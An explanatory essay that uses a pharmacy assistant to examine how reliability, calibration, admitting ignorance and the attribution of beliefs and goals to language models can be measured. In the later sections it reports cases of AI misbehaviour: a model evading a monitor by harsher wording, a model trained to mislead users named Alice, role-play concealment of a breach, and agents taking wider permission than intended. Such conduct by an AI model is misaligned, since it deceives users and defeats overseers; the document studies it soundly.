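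The full consistency score also includes how much an agent's actions and costs vary between runs. An early version of the formula for outcomes gave zero to every task on which the five results weren't all the same. The Princeton team's website, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains the correction.

The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026. Over that time, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) rose only a little. The tracker lists agents with accuracies from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Most agents handled tool failures well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble and reduced some agents' accuracy by about a fifth. This matters for the pharmacy because its customers will word the same request in hundreds of ways.

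Reliability rose so little partly because of how the researchers measured it. An agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, and only four of the other 14 did better. If an agent improves from failing a task every time to succeeding half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Users may therefore see many fewer failures even when the reliability score barely rises. However, accurate agents still succeed on some runs of a task and fail on others, even with the temperature at zero.

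Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters, but their safety formula can hide them too. An agent that causes harm of the highest severity (severity 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that breaks a minor rule (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks. The pharmacy would do better to set a separate limit on dangerous errors, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham do for ridiculous answers.

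### Confidence that matches accuracy

The pharmacy could tolerate a higher failure rate if the assistant could flag the answers likely to be wrong, because a pharmacist could then check them. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. To measure calibration, testers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

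A fairly small gap between an assistant's confidence and its accuracy can change what it should do. An assistant that is 99% sure it has understood a request should ask a ten-second question only if a mistake would waste more than about 17 minutes. If it is actually right only 90% of the time, that threshold falls to 100 seconds.

To decide which answers to check, the pharmacist needs discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An assistant that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and gets 90% right is perfectly calibrated, but all its answers look equally doubtful. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the pharmacist has time to check the 100 with the lowest confidence. She will find about two of the errors if the scores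 are uninformative and all 20 if they discriminate perfectly.

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it had finished a task. Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination, which is how well confidence ratings separate successes from failures, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Discrimination scores range from 0.54 to 0.75 on Princeton's tracker, which combines the two tests.

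The airline tasks are the closest to a pharmacy's work. All the agents were overconfident on them. For most agents, keeping only the answers they were most confident about raised accuracy no more than keeping answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Results from only 26 tasks are weak evidence about any particular model, but they are a good reason for the pharmacy to test whether confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) before it relies on those scores to choose what a pharmacist sees.

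### Admitting ignorance

An assistant that is unsure can also say so instead of guessing. Ordinary exam scoring discourages this. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both get 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs w points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with probability p of being right then pays only when p − (1 − p) × w > 0, that is, when

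p > w / (1 + w).

If a wrong answer costs 9 points, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

The guessing rate is a useful measure here. Of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, it is the share that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. Suppose a bold assistant is asked 100 questions and gets 80 right and 18 wrong and declines 2, while a cautious one gets 75 right and 5 wrong and declines 20. The bold assistant has a guessing rate of 90% and the cautious one 20%. The bold assistant is more accurate, but for questions about medicines the pharmacy should prefer the cautious one, because it gives fewer than a third as many wrong answers and a pharmacist can deal with the 20 questions it declines.

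Models differ in how readily they express doubt. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to label failed answers from *Humanity's First Exam*. By its labels, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. When a different model did the labelling, the figures were 26%, 10% and 6%, so the ranking seems more reliable than the exact percentages. The models rarely declined to give any definite answer, doing so in 4% of wrong answers overall.

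These figures don't show which model's hedging is most useful, because Kelly and colleagues didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right. An assistant that ended every reply with "but please check with a pharmacist" would hedge on all of its errors, but customers would soon stop reading the warning.

### Testing after launch

Once the assistant is in use, real messages can add to the evidence. If pharmacists grade a random 250 replies a month, they will have 3,000 after a year. But these can be counted together only if the assistant stays the same. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability applies to the exact configuration that produced it, and that a new model, prompt or tool calls for retesting whatever it could affect. If a pharmacy's supplier updates the model every two months, the pharmacy would have only 500 graded replies for each version. Even if none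 of them contained an error, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

Complaints are easier to collect, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how many people used the assistant. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 times that self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. The manufacturers rank differently by total events than by events per mile. Similarly, a rise from 20 complaints to 30 is an improvement if the number of customers has doubled.

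Failures can also cluster, which makes trends look more certain than they are. The rate for Waymo's cars seemed to be falling slightly when Pan and colleagues assumed events occurred independently. Once they allowed for extra variation in the monthly counts, they could not distinguish the trend from no change. At the pharmacy, one badly worded leaflet could cause twenty misreadings in a week, and the quiet week after it would not show that the assistant had improved.

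## When is it justified to attribute beliefs and goals to the system?

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant whether she can take "these" with her heart tablets, meaning the ibuprofen, and it replies, "Yes, up to eight a day." She knows from the packets that eight a day is the limit for paracetamol, so she concludes that it thinks she meant the paracetamol. She couldn't have learned this from an error rate for thousands of customers. The belief she attributes to the assistant explains its reply and lets her predict others without knowing anything about the program. If she asks whether to take them with food, it will probably say that she needn't, and if she types "I meant the ibuprofen", it will change its answer.

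People who build software with dialogue systems also attribute beliefs to them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a programmer who decides that Google's model Gemini "thinks" the project uses one packaging tool when it uses another. The programmer names the right tool in the prompt and tries again. Attributing a belief in this way is useful as long as the predictions based on it come true. Philosophers disagree about whether successful prediction also makes the attribution correct, which affects how much more a user can safely conclude from it.

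### Treating a system as rational

The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this way of predicting a system the intentional stance. You decide to treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. Then you predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, repeat Dennett's example of a chess program. It is usually easier to predict the program's next move by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by following its calculations.

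The pharmacy's dialogue system receives the conversation, the basket and the prescription record, so it ought to believe that the basket contains ibuprofen and that the customer takes apixaban. Because its purpose is to help customers safely, it should warn her about taking the two together. It receives no information about the tablets in her bathroom cabinet, so she shouldn't expect it to take them into account.

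Sometimes it works better to predict a system's behavior from how it is designed than from beliefs and goals. Dennett called this the design stance. For example, if a reply stops in the middle of a sentence, the operator has probably set a limit on its length. Attributing a belief or a wish to the assistant would not explain the cutoff, but knowing how the service works would.

A bigger difficulty for the pharmacy is that the procedure starts from what the system ought to believe, so its first prediction is nearly always that the assistant will answer correctly. Stephen Stich, another philosopher, raised a similar objection in the case of people, who often have beliefs that a rational person in their position wouldn't. To explain a misreading, the customer has to reason backwards from the reply to a belief that would make it sensible. This is less certain than reasoning forwards, because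 more than one belief may fit.

### McCarthy's two conditions

The computer scientist John McCarthy distinguished between legitimate and useful attributions in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). An attribution is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps somebody understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair it.

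McCarthy attributes three possible beliefs to a thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He considers this legitimate, partly as a provocation, but hardly useful, because anyone can understand a thermostat without it. Such attributions are most useful for systems whose workings people know very incompletely. In his view, they can still be useful when someone has a program's complete listing, because the program's current state may be hidden and simulating it may be far too slow. A language model's developers are in roughly this position, because they have every number in the model but can't tell from those numbers what it will misunderstand next.

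McCarthy's own house gave him an example of how attributing beliefs and goals to a system can help with repairs. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed the rooms were cold or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Neither did; a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. The pharmacy faces a similar question when a customer agrees to swap her ibuprofen for paracetamol and the ibuprofen stays in the basket. The assistant may have taken her reply as a refusal, in which case the assistant needs fixing, or it may have sent the right instruction to ordering software that failed, in which case the software does.

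The condition for legitimacy is hard to meet because an attribution to a person carries a lot of information. If a pharmacist knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with apixaban, you can expect her to say so, to object when a colleague puts both in one bag, and to give the same answer about Nurofen, which is a brand of ibuprofen. An assistant might state the danger but not do the other two. Llama 2 70B had this kind of gap when it predicted its opponent's moves in rock, paper, scissors almost perfectly but failed to exploit those predictions.

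McCarthy therefore judges a whole set of beliefs together. The set should include the obvious consequences of its members, be as consistent as possible, and change for good reasons, such as a new observation. The system should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and it should believe what it asserts unless it has a reason to lie. He prefers the smaller of two sets that explain the behaviour equally well. By these criteria, an assistant that warns against ibuprofen but approves Nurofen, a brand of ibuprofen, doesn't simply "know that ibuprofen is dangerous with apixaban". The narrower description that it warns when the word "ibuprofen" appears would predict its replies better.

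### The view that successful prediction is enough

Interpretationism goes further than McCarthy's advice about when to use words like "belief". It holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, whatever happens inside it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's statement that such a system "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

Without a standard for "well enough", the view would imply that a falling apple wants to reach the ground. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, suggest that the attribution must give a sufficiently simple explanation whose predictions are accurate in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that haven't arisen. Explaining the apple's fall by gravity is at least as simple as explaining it by a desire, and predicts more. But when somebody buys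 a coffee, an explanation from cell biology would be far more complicated than "she wanted a coffee", and the added accuracy wouldn't justify the complexity. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply a similar standard to language models, looking for something whose behaviour can be predicted from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires.

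Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models meet this standard, but they start from the opposite view, that a model is more like a library or a photocopier. If a page about Shakespeare falls into a photocopier by accident, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because the person who wrote the page did. They argue that even a new sentence can borrow its meaning in this way, since the model copies its words and its intelligible form from human writing. The model needs no beliefs or intentions for its text to have meaning in this sense.

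They then asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably no one had ever used it for him, so its reference can't come from earlier texts. They argue that the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts what the model would say if asked where Starlight was born.

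Perhaps people's intentions supply the reference instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who trained the model, designed it, wrote the prompt or read the reply. They doubt that the prompt's author is essential, because the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had produced the same prompt. They find the reader the most promising candidate, but object that a reader can also make sense of words the wind has drawn in sand. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the designers' intentions as the source. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that the outputs have literal meaning, arguing that a model can't plausibly have the kind of intentions that such meaning requires.

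Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs and intentions. One transcript is weak evidence even for this, because it doesn't show that GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre before it wrote the name "Marion Starlight". It could have written the name and a first fact, then chosen each later fact to fit the earlier ones, arriving at Robespierre along the way. Rerunning the reply many times from just after the name would help to distinguish these possibilities. If some continuations described Marie Antoinette, the model had probably not yet decided whom it meant when it wrote the name.

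Other philosophers also want evidence from inside the system. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines a model's internal representations along with its dispositions to act. If a user mentions an allergy to a medicine and the assistant later avoids recommending it, an interpretationist can say that the assistant believes she is allergic. A representationalist would also look for an internal state that represents the allergy and helps produce the later reply.

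### Shorthand and role play

People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that a phone thinks it is in the car park. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) regards this as harmless because nobody asks the watch to get it right next time. It is less clear that such talk is harmless with a dialogue system, because people do ask it to try harder, and telling it to "think step by step" could improve its answers. People may then be tempted to assume that it has a person's other capacities too.

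Shanahan compares a man called Bob with BOT, a simple question-answering program. Alice asks both which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob understands that Alice is asking, has some idea of what she already knows, and could look at a map if she doubted him. BOT continues a text that its operators have laid out like the script of a play, with Alice's question as the latest line. Alice can casually say that both knew the answer, but in Shanahan's view BOT doesn't know it in the full sense, because it can't check its words against the world.

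An interpretationist can reply that describing a system's machinery doesn't settle whether it has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald point out that physics could presumably predict what people do, yet people's beliefs still explain it. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) likewise criticises attempts to debunk all talk of mental states in language models. Shanahan's argument is also weaker against many current systems than against BOT. He distinguishes the bare language model from the system around it, and allows that a richer system might deserve to be described as having mental states. The pharmacy's assistant, for example, can look up the basket and correct itself if the ibuprofen has gone, though it still can't see which packet the customer is holding.

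Sceptics have an answer to the argument from good conversation. According to Freire and colleagues, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to somebody soon fades with ELIZA but survives long exchanges with a modern model. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that better performance might just strengthen the ELIZA effect. This reply weakens an argument from impressions, but it does much less to weaken an attribution that predicts what the system will do in new circumstances. ELIZA's users could rarely have made such predictions by assuming that it understood them.

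Shanahan and colleagues later proposed describing a model's dialogue as role play. An actor who plays a doctor and says "I think it's appendicitis" is telling the audience what the character thinks, and may have no view of their own. Similarly, a model that plays a helpful assistant produces what such an assistant would say, and the "I" in its replies needn't describe the model. A user can still predict the replies from the character's beliefs and goals. But a model instructed to play an experienced pharmacist may also falsely claim to have worked in a pharmacy for twenty years, because the character would say so.

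Playing a role and holding a belief can have different effects. Smith and colleagues examined test prompts that gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a role to play. In one, it was a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, tempted to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini assured him that the documents were safe and added stage directions about its posture and gaze. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always went back to being Gemini. When its instructions stated that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to talk it out of this. They interpret the second case as a changed belief. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so plain obedience is a less likely explanation.

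The pharmacy can attribute beliefs and goals to its assistant without deciding whether the assistant really has them or only acts as if it does. The attribution justifies relying on predictions that somebody has checked, in circumstances similar to those in which they were checked. If a customer finds that the assistant took "these" to mean paracetamol, she can rely on that when she words her next message. She can't infer that the assistant will remember the correction next week or put the right packet in the basket.

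### Several explanations for one reply

Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which any two help to predict the third. A dog that wants some unattended food will take it if it believes nobody is watching. Since people know dogs like food, they can reason from the action back to the belief. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's goal. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, so an observer who sees only the action has to guess both the belief and the goal.

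Suppose the assistant answers the question about "these" with a bare "Yes, that's fine." At least three pairs fit:

| What it believes | What it wants | If she adds "I mean the ibuprofen" |
|---|---|---|
| She means the paracetamol | To answer correctly | Changes to no |
| She means the ibuprofen, which is safe with apixaban | To answer correctly | Stays yes |
| She means the ibuprofen, which is dangerous with apixaban | To make the sale | Stays yes |

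The first would call for better interpretation of messages, the second for better information about medicines, and the third for different training. Naming the drug distinguishes the first from the others. Asking when nothing is for sale might distinguish the last two, but someone could then suggest that the assistant wants to agree with customers, which would also fit the new reply.

The system may also have no belief about the customer at all. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has made its owner think it needed the toilet. It may have planned this, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One clue is whether it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. Smith and colleagues raise the same question about a model that researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. They rewarded the model for favouring some nationalities and used a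 monitor to penalise any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of harsher wording.

Some of this uncertainty is harmless. When a man says he left his keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but we can predict that he will need a visitor's pass either way. Similarly, it rarely matters whether the assistant takes "these" to mean "the ibuprofen" or "the second item in the basket", unless the basket is rearranged so that the two descriptions refer to different items.

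McCarthy expected that people would rarely find two very different attributions that were equally good. He compared the problem to breaking a cipher, where two solutions almost never fit the same message unless it is very short. A long record of one person's behaviour is like a long message, but a chat with a pharmacy's assistant may last only four turns, so more than one attribution might fit it. Combining chats helps only if the same beliefs lie behind all of them, and Smith and colleagues point out that a model's beliefs change with context far more than an animal's or a person's do.

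Chatbots also lack a clear line between speaking and acting. The best evidence that a person is lying is often an action that contradicts their words, such as selling shares they have just recommended. If a chatbot calls ibuprofen safe in one conversation and dangerous in another, there are only two statements to compare, and neither is obviously the one it believes. An agent that can change pharmacy orders provides better evidence, since the pharmacy can compare the order with what the agent said.

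Even a system's actions can have more than one explanation. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as wider permission than anyone intended. They may have misunderstood the instructions or pursued the task too persistently, and the behaviour fits both. A company doesn't always need to know which explanation is right before acting. If the pharmacy's software prevents the assistant from cancelling prescriptions, the assistant can't cancel the apixaban refill, whether through misunderstanding or excessive persistence.

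### Who or what has the belief?

If a customer says of a dialogue system, "it thinks I meant the paracetamol", and this is true, something must have that belief. The whole model is a poor candidate, since it is answering thousands of people at once who mean different things. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one chip can handle many conversations at once, and the company may process successive messages of a single conversation in different cities.

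In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. As Beckmann and Butlin explain his view, the same entity continues even if the company switches models halfway through.

Beckmann and Butlin think that switching to a different model mid-conversation replaces the believer. A model stores intermediate results for each token it reads or writes and uses them to produce the next one. These results can include something like a plan. When Claude had to find a rhyme for "grab it", researchers detected a representation of "rabbit" before it had started the line ending in that word. If a different model took over after the line's opening words, "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". The same model on a different server would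 reread the conversation and rebuild almost the same internal states. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer Chalmers's other candidate, a single model running in a single conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin add the persona as a candidate for what holds the beliefs and goals. A persona is a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. A user can sometimes push a model out of this character partway through a conversation, and the beliefs and goals previously attributed to it then stop predicting its replies. The believer might therefore be a persona within one conversation, or a persona that a model adopts in many. They consider both views serious alternatives and allow that no single answer may be right for every purpose.

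For the pharmacy, which replies count as evidence depends on the belief. "Ibuprofen is dangerous with apixaban" should hold in every conversation in which the model plays the assistant, so replies to other customers are evidence about it. "This customer means the ibuprofen" exists only in that customer's conversation, so thousands of correct replies to other people don't show that the assistant has this belief. If the supplier saves money by passing long chats to a cheaper model, even the earlier messages in her conversation are weaker evidence, because the new model will interpret "these" afresh and may take it to mean the paracetamol.

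## Can an attribution of beliefs or goals be tested?

A customer who works out which tablets the assistant thinks she means can use that belief to predict its other replies. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models cases that each depended on an uncertain yes-or-no fact, and asked for 16 different answers about each case. They then checked whether one hidden number per case, which they call a latent belief, could predict all 16 answers.

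### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles argue about who is a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social-science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

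Three of the 16 answers were about likelihood: a probability, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these came in matched sets of three that call for the same decision in different words. If p is the probability of kidney disease, one set works out like this:

| Instruction | When to say yes |
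|---|---|
| Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | p ≥ 1/3 |
| Take a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not | 2p − (1 − p) > 0, so p > 1/3 |
| Decide whether to screen, when a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm | 2p > 1 − p, so p > 1/3 |

A model should answer yes to all three if it assigns a probability of 40%, and no to all three if it assigns 20%.

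Smolin and Wilder assume that the chance of a yes depends on the latent belief z as follows:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z),

where the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Each case has its own z. Each of the 13 decisions has its own α and β, which stay the same across cases. A model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β, and the value of z at that point is its threshold. The equation can then be rewritten without logarithms:

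odds of a yes = (odds of z ÷ odds of the threshold)^β.

Suppose the threshold is 1/3 (odds of 0.5) and the latent belief is 1/2 (odds of 1), so the belief's odds are twice the threshold's. If β is 1, the odds of a yes are 2, or a 67% chance. If β is 4, they are 16, or a 94% chance. A model with a high β therefore switches from no to yes almost as soon as its belief passes the threshold, while a model with a β near zero makes decisions that hardly depend on its belief.

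β has to be positive, so that a stronger belief never makes a yes less likely. Without this rule, z might not behave like a belief at all. A doctor who screened patients with a 10% or a 60% chance of disease, but not those with a 30% chance, wouldn't be acting on the chance of disease. The rule also prevents z from becoming a code. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 8,192 possible patterns, and if any link were allowed, each pattern could have its own value of z. One number would then "explain" even 13 coin tosses. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, show that a rule of this kind holds for any agent that roughly pursues what it prefers, even if it sometimes chooses at random and nobody knows its preferences.

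### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one group of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and less capable ones scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible curve, did not detectably improve the predictions.

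They also tested whether the predictions transferred. They replaced the fitted thresholds with the ones in the instructions, estimated the model from two of the three wordings, and predicted decisions under the third. They did the same across domains, for example by estimating the model from decisions about kidney disease and Werewolf and predicting decisions about social science. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, even when both the wording and the domain were new, but became much worse for less capable models. These accurate predictions are stronger evidence for the attribution than the first result, because we would not expect a mere summary of how a model answers one kind of question to predict its answers to another.

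Smaller models also showed framing effects: their decisions depended on which of the equivalent wordings they received. They often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the matching decision about screening, though Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion rather than a mistake. The framing effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Of the three models whose thresholds the paper illustrates, GPT-5.6 Terra had the thresholds closest to those it was instructed to use.

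A model can be coherent in this way and still be wrong. A simple kidney-risk calculator that compared its score with each threshold would also do very well. An interpretationist, who holds that successful prediction is enough for belief, could say the calculator has one very limited belief about each patient. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

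The scores may also depend heavily on the cases. An 80-year-old with diabetes is at much greater risk than a healthy 25-year-old, and any model that accounts for this will tend to give the older patient a higher probability and decide to screen them more often. The hidden number might then describe the patient as much as the model. One check would be to predict one model's decisions from another's stated probabilities. Another is to hold the patient constant and see whether the model's answers still vary together.

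### Beliefs that form during the reasoning

Smolin and Wilder did hold the case constant in a further experiment with two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model reason about the question five separate times, without asking for a number. They then had the model continue from each piece of reasoning to a probability, five times over. This gave 25 probabilities for each case, in five groups that each shared the same reasoning.

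About half of the variation in probabilities within a case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. None of it would have if the reasoning made no difference, and all of it would have if the reasoning fully determined the answer.

The researchers then collected all 16 answers after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better, sometimes much better, than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. So the hidden number reflects the model's reasoning as well as the patient. But answers from different reasoning still predicted one another fairly well, as you would expect if part of the belief comes from the model's training and part from what it has just written. These results fit Beckmann and Butlin's preference for attributing beliefs to a model running in a single conversation, at least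 when the belief concerns that conversation.

The result also affects how the pharmacy should investigate a complaint. If it sends the customer's message to the assistant again, the assistant will write new reasoning and may form a different belief about which tablets she meant. The pharmacy would do better to save the original reasoning and have the assistant continue from there.

### When stated confidence and action diverge

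In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three situations and found cases where models acted against their own stated confidence.

In the first test, a model estimated the probability of a future event and then, in response to a separate prompt, bet on it at a prediction market's odds. If it estimated 70% and the market's price implied 50%, it should have bet on the event. Each model bet on the side its own estimate favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Most models had bet correctly on a fair coin, which suggests they could do the arithmetic. But a fair coin has no likelier side, so betting on one can't reveal whether a model simply backs the likelier outcome. Such a model would wrongly bet on an event that it estimated at 70% when the market's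 price implied 90%. Some of the contradictions may therefore come from confusion about betting and not from a lack of beliefs.

In another test, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. A consistent model should search more often when its confidence is low. Most did so only moderately, and for some combinations of model and measure, confidence and searching were practically unrelated. Finally, the researchers told each model that its answer was wrong. Models sometimes abandoned answers they had been confident in and defended ones they had doubted. GPT-4o did best on this test, while the two Gemini models did no better than much smaller ones.

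Good calibration didn't guarantee consistent action. The average correlation between calibration and consistency across the experiments was only 0.17. A pharmacy that has checked its assistant's calibration still has to check that the assistant asks a question when its confidence is low. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models gave informative confidence scores but mostly kept answering instead of abstaining when wrong answers carried a heavy penalty.

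Yamin and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contains everything the model uses to decide, then among patients with the same stated probability, those it diagnoses should be no more likely to be ill than the others. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability and diagnoses 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 are ill, but only 10 of the other 60, its decisions reflect something that the 30% left out.

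Every model failed this test on all four medical tasks. But for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by only 5–6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama. Even a model with a single clear belief could fail if it rounded its estimates. If it reported 30% for everything between 25% and 35% but diagnosed only the patients above 32%, its decisions would give information about the risk that the rounded figure left out. Such a model would still diagnose more often as its stated probability rose, and the tested models usually did too. Decisions clearly moved the wrong way in only one of the 16 combinations of model and task.

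Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tested whether models revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. The pharmacy used this rule to update its estimate after its assistant passed a test. Some ways of presenting the evidence led to nearly correct updates, while others seemed to trigger a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results than exact calculation did. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' underlying assumptions about the world were wrong, since an exact calculation from bad assumptions can be worse than a rough correction.

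Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when updating beliefs, but did much better when they could reason at length and run code. These studies don't directly contradict Smolin and Wilder, because a model may update a belief badly and still act on it consistently.

Pal and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's. Part of the difference comes from the measures. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease, then turns down a bet that is worth taking whenever the chance is above 1/3. Pal and colleagues' method counts this as a contradiction. In Smolin and Wilder's main analysis, the same choice could be perfectly predictable, because the analysis fits a threshold to the model's behavior, and a model that always waits for 50% before betting has a threshold of 50%. Smolin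 and Wilder also combine several answers to estimate a belief, so one unreliable probability affects the estimate less.

But the strongest models also did well when Smolin and Wilder measured them against the instructed thresholds, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the difference between the studies. Newer models probably explain much of it, since coherence rose with capability in Smolin and Wilder's study and Pal and colleagues' models are all older than GPT-5. Capability isn't sufficient, though, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder usually specified when to say yes, whereas Pal and colleagues' models had to judge when they were unsure enough to search, or had to withstand an objection from the user. No model appears in both studies, so we can't yet tell how much each factor contributes. Running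 GPT-5.6 Terra through Pal and colleagues' tests would help. Until then, the pharmacy has good reason to expect a recent model to follow an explicit threshold, but much less reason to expect it to choose a sensible one unprompted.

### Measuring a goal

Smolin and Wilder usually stated the goal in their instructions by naming a threshold or a payoff. But a customer who wonders whether the assistant is trying to protect her or sell her something has to infer its goal from what it does.

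*Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) compares two descriptions of a system's behaviour. One treats the system as a device, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, and the other treats it as an agent, which chooses outputs that serve a goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the behaviour alone. For example, Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. A fixed rule describes this model at least as well as a wish to deceive Alice does.

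MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random choice would. In the simplest case, the score is the average over choices of

log₂(probability of the choice, given the goal ÷ probability of the choice at random).

Suppose the assistant recommends one of two painkillers to each customer and picks the safer one 90% of the time. If we assume it aims for safety but errs 10% of the time, we predict the safer painkiller with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Under random choice, each has probability 0.5. The score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53. An assistant that always picked the safer painkiller would score 1, and one that picked at random would score 0.

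A high score doesn't identify a unique goal. If the safer painkiller is always the more expensive one, the goal of making money gets the same score as the goal of safety. If the safer painkiller is always paracetamol, the fixed rule "recommend paracetamol" gets that score too. The pharmacy needs cases where these explanations predict different recommendations, such as a customer who is allergic to paracetamol, or one for whom the cheapest product is the safest.

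In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) separate them differently, by guaranteeing an outcome regardless of the system's response and seeing whether that response changes. If a model tells a user with a heart attack to call an ambulance, but tells the same user to take aspirin when an ambulance is already on its way, then by their definition it intended to get the user to call one. The pharmacy could have a customer mention that she already has paracetamol at home. An assistant whose only goal was for her to have a safe painkiller would stop offering to sell her some, while one whose goal was the sale would continue.

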